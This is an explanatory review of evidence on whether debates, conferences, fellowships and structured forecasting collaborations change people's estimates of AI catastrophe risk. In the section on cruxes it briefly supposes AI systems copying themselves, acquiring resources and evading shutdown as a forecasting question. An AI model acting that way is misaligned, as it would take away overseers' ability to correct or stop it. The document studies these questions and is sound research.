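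A single show of hands can reflect who came to an event, but not whether the event changed their views. At a debate held with the effective altruism society at University College London, about two thirds of the students raised their hands when a participant asked who thought AI was an existential risk. The organiser, who gave this figure from memory in *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate*, guessed that less than a quarter of the audience had read about AI safety or otherwise engaged with it. If that guess is right, many of those who raised their hands were worried before the community had much chance to influence them. They also answered in front of their friends, which attendees at Harvard did not have to do.

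#### Debates at the community's own gatherings

AI-safety gatherings also hold debates, but audience votes during them do not necessarily measure beliefs about risk. At LessOnline in June 2026, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, defended the claim that AI would probably cause human extinction. He split the claim into three parts: superintelligent AI is coming soon, people will fail to align the first such systems, and the outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded. Attendees challenged each part, one at a time, and the audience voted on when to replace the challenger (Shapira, 2026, *Will AI actually destroy humanity*).

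Unlike a lecture, this format lets sceptics speak. But it also resembles the pattern that troubled Nuño Sempere, in which newcomers separately bring their objections to someone who has answered them many times before. A challenger may lose to Shapira because the objection is bad or because Shapira has had more practice. The audience would have to judge which, probably without hearing anyone combine the strongest objections.

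Debating in public also makes it harder for the speakers to learn. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* describes the work of an organiser who thinks debaters avoid admitting where they are wrong because they worry too much about how they appear to the audience. The organiser looked for ways to protect the speakers' status, and tried this in two debates at The Curve with stronger moderation than usual. If speakers never concede a point, listeners have more trouble telling which arguments failed, and may judge by which speaker seemed to be winning. In *This House Debates AI*, a study of 100 debates between a language model and experienced human debaters on other subjects, people who rated the debates tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won. Thinking a side had won may have changed their views, but they may also have thought it won because its arguments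 had already persuaded them.

### One speaker or two sides

The Harvard audience moved towards the only person making a sustained case, and the Toronto audience barely moved. One natural explanation is that a talk gives people reasons to change their minds in one direction, while a debate gives them reasons to change in both. Suppose a worried speaker alone would persuade 20 people in an audience of 100, and a sceptic alone would persuade a different 20. If they debate and each persuades 15, the totals stay the same, although 30 people have changed their minds. The net swing after a debate can therefore be small even when people have learned a good deal.

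If this explanation is right, attendees at a conference where nearly all the speakers are worried should become more worried than they would if the same speakers shared the time with informed sceptics. This would be true even if every speaker were honest and nobody felt any social pressure. Listeners could correct for this by asking what a good opponent would have said, but newcomers are the least able to do that. Kestin, the moderator at Harvard, tried to supply the missing objections, but Soares had no opponent on stage trying to beat him.

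Comparing the two events cannot establish that format made the difference, because they also differed in many other ways. People at Harvard gave a probability, while voters in Toronto chose between two answers. Kestin and Soares matched people's answers as the event ended, while the Munk organisers compared a vote in the hall with later replies from whoever chose to send them. AI also progressed rapidly in the nearly three years between the events, so arguments that seemed far-fetched to a listener in 2023 might have seemed plausible in 2026. The speakers also differed in skill and reputation.

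The format can change who attends, too. The debate at University College London drew 60 or 70 people, about ten times the group's usual attendance, and its organiser thought this was mainly because debates are more entertaining than talks. People who come to be entertained may be easier or harder to persuade than people who come to hear an author they admire, so if debates and talks change estimates by different amounts, the cause could be the audience rather than what happened on stage.

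The 2016 debate in New York is a further reason for doubt. It also had two speakers on each side, yet its audience moved 29 points towards distrust of AI. Even if confusion about the motion caused half of that swing, the other half would still be larger than the rise at Harvard. Balanced debates evidently do not always favour the optimists or leave totals unchanged.

A better test would randomly divide people who had signed up for the same evening into four groups. One could hear Soares alone, another a debate between him and a sceptic, a third the sceptic alone, and the fourth a talk on an unrelated subject. All four would answer the Harvard question before the event, straight afterwards and some months later. Repeating this on different nights with different pairs of speakers, and with several hundred people in each group, could separate the effect of the format from the skill of one speaker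 and the tastes of one audience.

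## Whether a conference or residential programme leaves a lasting change

The Harvard survey could not show whether the rise in estimates lasted. The effect of a weekend conference or a residential course might last longer, because people have days to absorb the arguments and may go home with new friends. To find out, researchers have to survey the same people again months later, along with similar people who did not attend.

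James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh compared attendees and non-attendees of EAGxAustralia, an effective altruism conference held in Melbourne in September 2023. Fodor and Tidmarsh were both on its organising committee. Over the next six months, the two groups' attitudes and behaviour changed little, and in similar ways. But the study asked how high a priority AI risk should be, not how probable a catastrophe is, so it is only indirect evidence about p(doom).

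### Six months after EAGxAustralia

In the weeks before the conference, Fodor and Tidmarsh sent a survey to the roughly 300 people who had a place. Sixty-five answered, and 38 of them answered again about six months later. The comparison group came from a mailing list, Facebook groups and personal invitations, and included a few people who had a place but did not go. In this group, 69 people answered the first survey and 40 answered the second.

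The surveys produced 20 numerical measures. Respondents reported how many of the movement's events they had attended in the past six months, how many of its members they knew well enough to ask for a favour, how much they had donated, and how important its principles were in their lives. They said how recently they had done eight things, such as reading the EA Forum or applying for a job at an EA organisation. They rated how high a priority the movement should give each of eight causes, including AI risk, on a scale from 0 to 4.

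On 19 of the measures, Fodor and Tidmarsh found no significant difference between the changes in the two groups. The exception was donations. Attendees' average donation over six months rose by A$43, while non-attendees' fell by A$1,263. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought this result was spurious. Many Australians donate at the end of the tax year in June, which fell within the six months before the first survey but not the six months before the second. Without the donors who seemed to have made end-of-tax-year donations, the gap shrank to A$341 and was no longer significant.

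An attendee's p(doom) could have risen a great deal without affecting any of these measures. Someone who arrives believing the risk is 10% may already rate AI a top priority, so she can't rate it higher if she leaves believing the risk is 40%. Someone else may come to expect a catastrophe but lower his rating because he concludes that the movement can do little to prevent it. The lowest score covered both "not a priority" and "insufficiently familiar", so a person might go from 0 to 3 just by learning what AI risk was. Still, if the conference had persuaded many previously unconcerned people that AI was likely to kill them, the ratings should have shown some sign of it.

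### Comparing the changes in two groups

Fodor and Tidmarsh used difference in differences, a method that subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Suppose attendees' average p(doom) rises from 12% to 18% over six months, while that of people who stayed at home rises from 8% to 13%. Five of the attendees' six points probably came from something that affected everyone, such as the release of a startling new AI model. The estimated effect of the conference would therefore be one point, rather than the six points estimated from a survey of attendees alone.

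The two groups do not need to start out alike. Before the Melbourne conference, attendees had on average 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, and had recently been to nearly twice as many of its events. A commenter on the EA Forum thought that differences this large made the comparison invalid. The reply was that the method only requires that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

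That assumption would be harder to defend in a study of p(doom). People with a dozen friends in the movement probably follow AI more closely than people with five, and may react more strongly to the same news. If so, their estimates would have risen faster even without a conference, and a researcher using this method would mistake the difference for an effect of the conference.

The timing of the surveys could also affect the comparison. The non-attendees answered the first survey in October and November 2023, some weeks after the attendees. That November, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive. Non-attendees who answered late might already have reacted to this news in their first answers, while attendees could react only in their second. The delay probably had little effect on answers about friends and podcasts, but anyone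 who repeats the study to measure p(doom) should survey both groups in the same week.

### Effects the study could have missed

Fodor and Tidmarsh had so few respondents that they could easily have missed a modest effect, such as one attendee in five moving up a step on one of the scales, for example from calling AI risk a high priority to calling it a top one. Using a tool built by Willem Sleegers, critics estimated that a study with groups of 38 and 40 would detect an effect of that size only about 23% of the time. Fodor and Tidmarsh would have needed around 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

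Fodor and Tidmarsh argued that their survey could detect real differences, since it had shown clear ones between the groups before the conference. A critic answered that the effect of a single weekend is likely to be much smaller than the gap between students who go to many events and professionals who don't. The critic is right. The study is evidence against a large average effect, and they say they can rule out effects above about 20% on most measures, but it provides little evidence about smaller ones.

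#### Regular attendees

Many attendees go to such conferences regularly. One commenter argued that these people should be about as likely to be getting less involved as more involved, so a survey would find no average change even if the conferences mattered a great deal. For example, a woman who attends every September might estimate the risk at 30% before and after each conference, but her estimate would fall to 20% if she stopped going. A researcher comparing her answers would conclude that the conferences had no effect on her.

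A co-author replied that a conference's influence should be strongest in the months just after it and weaker by the time of the next one, so attendees should have been more active in the six months after September than in the six months before. The commenter expected the benefits to last much more evenly through the year. The co-author conceded that the survey could not detect an influence on regular attendees that lasted for years, but pointed out that each further conference would then add little.

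A molecular biologist who had attended, and believed she was one of the 38, suggested that many attendees could not have changed much. Some already worked for the movement, donated a tenth of their income and went to every event. Others were too poor or too busy to do more. She admitted that she was partly looking for explanations that would let her keep believing the conferences were valuable.

#### People who change a great deal

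The events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the EAGx conferences, did not expect Fodor and Tidmarsh's survey to change its approach. The team thinks much of a conference's value comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator, and would not expect this kind of survey to detect them. Fodor and Tidmarsh had raised this possibility themselves. If a tenth of attendees changed course, their 38 respondents would include only about four such people.

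The same could be true of estimates of risk. If four of the 38 had moved from 10% to 50% and nobody else had moved, the average would have risen by about four points, even though nobody's estimate had changed by that amount. A researcher would need to publish the spread of individual changes as well as the average. But Fodor and Tidmarsh also warned that such possibilities should not distract from their main finding that they had no evidence of a significant effect on most attendees.

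A large change seems plausible among first-time attendees. One commenter became a professional organiser in the movement after a first EAGx conference, and found that a later EA Global had much less effect. Fodor and Tidmarsh considered asking who was new, but decided against it because newcomers are often already becoming much more involved, which makes it hard to tell how much the conference added. A study with enough newcomers could compare them with people who had just discovered the movement but missed the conference.

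#### Changes of belief without changes of behaviour

More than half of the 20 measures concerned what people did or whom they knew, but beliefs can change without affecting either. According to *Analyze transcripts*, about half of the AI researchers Vael Gates followed up said their interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work. If attendees in Melbourne responded similarly, questions about volunteering and job applications would miss most of the people whose beliefs had changed.

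Six months may also be long enough for people to forget why they changed their minds. Attendees have told CEA's events team in follow-up surveys that after three to six months they don't really remember their conversations. Someone who forgets a persuasive conversation may return to her old estimate, or she may keep the new one without remembering the reasons for it, which would make it hard for her to notice if those reasons turned out to be wrong.

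### Applicants who just missed a place

For larger conferences, Fodor and Tidmarsh recommended a randomised experiment. Organisers could take about 60 borderline applicants, admit half at random, and question everyone six months later. The molecular biologist objected that borderline applicants differ from the most committed ones, who would always get in. She also thought rejection might push people away from the movement, which could make attendees seem keener by comparison even if the conference had not changed them.

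Leaf, a British organisation for talented teenagers, came close to such an experiment in 2023, according to its *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*. Its Changemakers Fellowship drew 755 applicants and included a week in an Oxford college, where participants discussed how to tackle problems such as the risk of human extinction. Three months later, the organisers compared accepted applicants with those they had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups had wanted to attend, so the rejected applicants are a much better comparison than people on a mailing list.

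Leaf found some positive changes, but fewer than its director had hoped for given the cost, and he stopped giving priority to residential programmes. The published summary has no figures and does not specify whether the survey covered AI. The result is still relevant to Nuño Sempere's worry about camps that separate young people from their normal lives. The organisers wanted participants to take these problems more seriously, so if a week at such a camp reliably transformed teenagers' beliefs, Leaf would probably have reported better results.

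Meeting in person may matter less than one would expect. An online history course that Leaf ran later in 2023 seemed to change university and career plans about as often as the residential programme. Its participants also reported a larger increase in support for efforts to influence the long-term future. However, different teenagers chose each programme, and participants' reports of how much a course changed them can be unreliable.

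### What courses and fellowships report

Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes a ten-week online course on AI safety, taken mostly by undergraduates. Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and only one said it had made them think it was less important. Two thirds had already read a book on AI safety, and 90% had already had some contact with effective altruism or the field.

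These students had much less social contact than participants in a residential programme. The only social event was at the start, and some students found that the others had their cameras off in the weekly discussions. Nearly half spent more than 30 hours a week on the work. This makes it more likely that they were responding to what they read than to a wish to belong. But they heard mostly one side of the argument, and Woodside, who managed the programme, later thought it should have included more arguments against AI risk.

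Another 41 students dropped out and did not answer. If none of them had come to see AI safety as more important, the share who did would fall from 70% to 42%. The graduates answered anonymously, but they were judging a programme that had paid them to attend, and they had to recall what they used to think. The survey also included a question about the probability of an existential catastrophe. Woodside does not compare those answers with any from before the course, so his report does not show whether the students' estimates rose.

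Asking people whether their views have changed can give a very different impression from comparing their answers before and after a course. After online courses in winter 2026, 82.5% of participants told Leaf that their views on the world's most pressing problems had shifted. In an earlier group, from summer 2025, 119 teenagers rated the importance of various causes before and after their course. Their average rating for risks from AI rose only from 3.29 to 3.61. Their rating for preventing pandemics rose more, from 2.97 to 3.53, and their rating for human rights fell.

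Both results may be accurate, since some teenagers could have raised their rating for AI while others lowered it, and even a slight change counts as a shift. But anyone who saw only the 82.5% would probably expect a larger change than a third of a point. Neither group was compared with a control group, and teenagers who didn't take the course might also have grown more concerned about AI during 2025.

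Other organisers report measures that help them run a programme but reveal little about participants' beliefs. In its review of 2025, CEA reported its largest EA Global so far, with the highest satisfaction and lowest cost per attendee in four years. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that half the participants in a course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact completed a project, up from 36% in the previous round. A programme can score well on these measures whether it raises estimates of risk, lowers them or leaves them unchanged.

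*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* summarises feedback from graduate students who took the course in autumn 2025. Some felt better informed, although their overall position had not radically changed. Others said the course had helped them separate speculative concerns from concrete technical problems. Some wanted more encouragement to challenge contested claims in the field. Only 21 of the 69 students filled in the questionnaire, and they did so after the course, so their answers can't show how common these reactions were.

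Organisers can also try to reduce social pressure. ERA, the Existential Risk Alliance, tried this during an eight-week research fellowship in Cambridge in 2023. It invited critics of effective altruism to speak, and Sempere ran a forecasting workshop. The organisers told the 24 fellows that people in intense intellectual settings can find it hard to think against the group, and asked anyone who felt this to tell them. Fellows rated the programme 8.4 out of 10 on average for the knowledge they had gained. The organisers believed there was no orthodoxy, and they may have been right, but anyone who had already adopted the group's view and no longer felt pressure would have had nothing to report.

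The organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of AI-safety hackathons, wrote that they had surveyed participants' attitudes to AI safety before and after two of the events. The results are not public, but the organisers offered to share them privately.

### Notes from before and after

In late March 2026, a student at Carnegie Mellon University flew to Boston for a three-day workshop run by AI-safety groups at MIT and Harvard. On the flight, the student wrote down some views to see how they would change, and later published them in *Are we cooked?*. The student thought that the world would not end in five years, so people should not drop out of university. The student also thought that AI companies were exaggerating the arms race with China, mainly to escape regulation, and that it might be easier to regulate AI or shut it down than to align it.

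On the second day, the student spent almost every minute from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day talking or thinking about AI. Several speakers argued that AI might automate all research within two or three years. By the flight home, the student saw real reasons to expect this, in effect thought superintelligence in the next couple of years was "not unrealistic", and felt less hostile to people who work at AI companies. But the student remained sceptical that AI would take over research, and still wanted strict regulation and planned to go to graduate school.

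This account includes both arguments and social pressure. The talks gave reasons the student had not taken seriously before. The student also had to defend an academic career to people who thought it would come too late to matter, and wondered whether a belief in "true knowledge" that AI could not replace was just a way of coping. The student felt alone for a few days afterwards, and learned that others who attend these workshops feel the same.

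The student never gives a probability, although on the workshop's first evening Ross Nordby of Anthropic asked the audience to write down how likely AI was to kill more than a billion people under various scenarios. If he had repeated the exercise on the last day and matched the answers, the workshop would have produced a small before-and-after survey with little extra effort.

One student's notes cannot show what a typical attendee experiences. The student also wrote the final reflections on the way home, exhausted and with a cold, and admitted that the views recorded beforehand were more extreme than what they had fully believed. But the notes do show that a person can give much more weight to a frightening possibility while changing few of their plans. The questions asked in Melbourne would not have detected that kind of change.

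Other participants report learning a lot without becoming clearly more or less worried. A first-time attendee at EAGx Boston, who had set goals in advance, held 19 half-hour conversations and felt they had taught as much as several months or even a year of ordinary life. The attendee came away thinking that AI policy was harder than expected but that efforts to understand the inner workings of AI models were more promising, and these two changes would push a risk estimate in opposite directions.

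A project manager from India went to a seven-day bootcamp in Lyon in 2026 partly to find out whether the arguments for AI risk were sound. *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* describes how the participant was surprised that people disagreed so openly about when advanced AI would arrive and whether the field relied too much on one philosophical tradition. The participant left with applications to write and people to ask for help, but the report doesn't state whether they found the arguments sound.

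### People who move to the Bay Area

No study seems to have measured people's p(doom) before they moved to the Bay Area and again after they had lived there for a while, so Sempere's impression that their estimates rise may be right but is untested.

The Melbourne results are weak evidence about the effect of living in a community like Berkeley's. EAGxAustralia lasted a weekend and covered many causes, and attendees then went back to their usual jobs and friends. Someone who moves to Berkeley may hear about AI at work, at home and at dinner for years. Even the mood at the movement's larger conferences can differ greatly from that in the Bay Area. One attendee at EA Global London in 2024 met almost nobody with extremely pessimistic beliefs about AI and sensed widespread distrust of the Bay Area's version of effective altruism, but admitted that like-minded people may have sought each other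 out.

Leaf's comparison suggests a way to study people who move. Fellowships in Berkeley could ask all applicants for their p(doom) before announcing decisions, ask again a year later, and compare those who just got in with those who just missed. Any effect could still come from living in Berkeley, from a year's work on AI safety, or from both. Including people who won similar fellowships in London or Cambridge would help to separate the two, because they would read many of the same papers but have different friends.

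## Whether long, structured argument changes estimates

Someone who moves to Berkeley encounters new arguments and makes new friends at the same time, so we can't tell from her experience which of them raised her estimate. A cleaner test would have sceptics spend weeks studying the case for AI risk without joining the community. If arguments alone can raise estimates, these sceptics should become more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice run something close to this test, and the sceptics' estimates hardly changed either time.

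### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked together and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write persuasive arguments.

AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the experts gave a 12% chance and the superforecasters 2.13%. The experts were also more worried about nuclear and biological dangers, but the gap was much wider for AI.

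*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several critics who doubted that the tournament's participants had really engaged with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant thought engagement declined during the tournament. Another, Peter McCluskey, had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. His experience contrasts with Nuño Sempere's worry that believers have a polished answer for every newcomer.

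### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its second study partly to answer these critics. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, usually with a neutral moderator. Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants took part from 1 April to 31 May 2023.

The sceptics came from the tournament, where they had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The organisers found the worried group by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, for recommendations and then searching more widely. They chose AI-safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, could explain it clearly, and seemed likely to put the risk above 10%. Several had good public records as forecasters.

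The organisers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten, though some worked longer without pay. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra preparation, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might make this the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

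Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators started discussions on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for evidence that might change their minds. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls.

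Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Worried, before | Worried, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
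| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who raised theirs only to correct a typing error. In the worried group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The gap between the two medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell.

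The debate may have had little to do with that. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the study began, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six who became less worried cited this attention. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because it had become more acceptable to discuss slowing AI development. Another of the three said thinking harder about regulation had also helped. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had come to think AI might take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and one gave no reason. Without a control group, the organisers could not tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway.

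The strict definition explains some of the disagreement between the groups, but not most of it. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 1% among sceptics and 32% among worried participants.

#### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, the organisers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics could explain why alignment might be hard and why AI systems with very different goals might all seek power. Concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be difficult and why people should distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

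Listing an argument is a fairly easy test, though. A reader on the EA Forum noticed that the sceptics' list left out the first argument on the worried group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. This reverses the sceptics' favourite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Carlsmith's method of multiplying probabilities gives a low risk when the steps lead to extinction and a high one when they lead to survival. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one worried participant making the survival argument, so it may not have come up much.

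Some participants also commented that the other group had misunderstood them. Of the eleven sceptics, seven were satisfied with the worried group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the worried participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not.

### What would change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which in this study meant questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. A good crux is both uncertain and important. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20% might think there is a 35% chance that AI systems will learn to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. They would raise their estimate to 28% if this happened and lower it to about 16% if it did not.

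The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four that people considered for about an hour each. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. If it did not, the worried participants would be somewhat reassured, because years would have passed without these abilities appearing.

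The organisers calculated that learning the answer to even this crux would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. The median person in each group would not change their estimate at all if the American economy grew by 4% a year, if the government made companies test their models before release, or if AI became a partisan issue.

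Probability theory also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% already averages to 0.1%, even if their estimate would otherwise fall to zero. They may still be wrong and have to raise their estimate a lot, but they can't predict that they will.

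Both groups would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves, whom they trusted far more than people on the other side. The sceptics' best crux was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group's best crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. That would lower the median worried participant's estimate to 6% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The worried group paid more attention to superforecasters than the sceptics did to alignment researchers.

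This resembles the deference that could raise a newcomer's estimate in Berkeley. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly treated their peers as a source of information, since if people whose reasoning they trust changed their minds, that would suggest something surprising had come to light. They do not rule out a wish to conform. In either case, people outside the Bay Area also rely on their peers when deciding what to believe about AI, and a superforecaster whose peers are mostly sceptics has a reason to stay sceptical.

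### Why the sceptics did not move

If 80 hours of reading and discussion raise the median sceptic's estimate by 0.02 percentage points, the arguments alone are unlikely to explain why someone's estimate rises to 50% after a year in Berkeley. This is good evidence for Sempere's side. A commenter on the EA Forum suggested that people worried about AI have little choice but to argue at length. Nobody has ever built a superhuman AI, so sceptics can simply point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen.

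Another commenter agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said it did not make long arguments more reliable. The commenter argued that if the case for high risk could not persuade clever people with a record of accurate predictions, it was probably not strong enough to overcome the general rule that long, complicated arguments about the future are wrong. The commenter also thought the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting that the risk was really 2% or 3%, while those worried about AI would have had to give up the belief that they might be among the most important people in history.

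The way the organisers chose the sceptics makes the result weaker evidence about people in general. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament designed to expose them to opposing arguments, and had finished it with estimates below 1%. Their median of 0.10% was lower than the typical superforecaster's estimate of extinction in the tournament, although the new question covered a slightly wider range of disasters. Anyone the arguments could easily persuade would probably not have qualified. The study also included no newcomers, the group whose estimates moved most at Harvard.

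Superforecasters may also have habits that make them slow to accept this conclusion. Many of the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption works well in forecasting competitions, where the questions on which superforecasters built their reputations stayed open for an average of 214 days, but it may not work for a question about the rest of the century. The worried started from a different precedent, that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Argument can't easily settle which precedent applies, because there has been only one species as intelligent as humans and no superhuman AI.

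Skilled forecasters don't always give low estimates of AI risk. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that 13 members of Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. An AI takeover need not kill anyone, so their estimate isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 2.13% for a catastrophe. But it is high enough to suggest that the tournament's superforecasters differ from people who are more worried about AI in something besides forecasting skill, perhaps in whom they talk to or which arguments they find natural.

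Temperament could explain part of the difference between the groups. The organisers noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, and wondered whether sceptics were more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the worried participants were more open to new experience. Nobody measured either trait. If the guesses are right, that part of the difference would be due to selection.

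#### Argument without company

The participants had some contact with each other, but it was different from the social life people find in Berkeley. They met on a forum and in video calls, belonged to one of two opposing groups, and went on living among their own friends and colleagues. Some called the other side a "team". One sceptic complained that worried participants spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". A sceptic who became convinced of the danger would have gained no new friends or job, and might have felt disloyal to their group. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether future collaborations would work better if participants spent time together in person.

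Rob Bensinger could therefore say that the study left out long immersion and peers to think with, which he thinks people need, and Sempere could say that it left out the social pressure. Both would predict that moving the same 22 people into a house in Berkeley for two months would change more minds, but they would disagree about whether the new estimates were better.

Arguments can change some beliefs without any social reward. In one experiment, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that presented evidence tailored to their reasons. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a follow-up, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. But a conspiracy theory is usually about things that have already happened, so an opponent can produce facts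 that contradict it. The sceptics in the institute's study mostly wanted facts of this kind about AI, such as an actual system that had sought power, and in 2023 people worried about AI could offer them mainly theory.

Experts in other fields also often fail to converge when they argue. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on research said the work had led to a change in beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. By a simple count, change was more common in the AI study, where 15 of 22 participants changed their estimates for reasons other than a typing error. But most of the changes were small, and the sceptics' changes largely cancelled out.

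### Who predicted AI progress better

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the tournament's forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Chance experts gave it | Chance superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
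| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, experts had given these outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. This supports Dylan Matthews's argument that people who took AI seriously early deserve some trust, and it weakens the sceptics' claim that the world changes slowly. Nine of the eleven sceptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters, the group that was more surprised.

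Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, and experts did so by more. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the climate questions, so this error is not direct evidence against those who were right about AI. But it suggests that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and that this tendency made forecasts about AI more accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

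The institute then compared how accurately each person had predicted the first three years with their estimate of long-term risk by 2100, and found almost no correlation. The test is weak because only a few of the questions concerned AI and three years is a short time. But the result means that nobody can yet settle the dispute by pointing to the better forecasters.

Superforecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also reports that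 his own numbers were too low.

### Estimates that moved with events

Since 2025 the institute has also regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. These surveys can show whether superforecasters change their minds as AI improves, though the superforecasters surveyed may not be the same people who took part in 2022 or 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares predictions that the same people made in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 about how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 stands for the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 for the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 10 for something comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters' average prediction rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between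 them more than halved. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

Superforecasters had also come to expect slightly earlier dates than experts. Assuming that AI able to outperform most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work arrives this century, their median year for it was 2047, against the experts' 2050. The survey can't prove that AI's progress caused these changes, and most individuals moved by less than a point. But nine months of news seems to have brought the two groups closer on AI's importance, whereas two months of argument in 2023 had done little to bring sceptics and worried participants closer on its dangers.

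The comparison has a serious weakness, because a person can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to kill people. In the same survey, about 70% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The sceptics already expected AI to become powerful in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that it would surpass humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. But they expected the consequences to come much later. The median sceptic thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant said 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of some terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, compared with 40%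 for the worried group.

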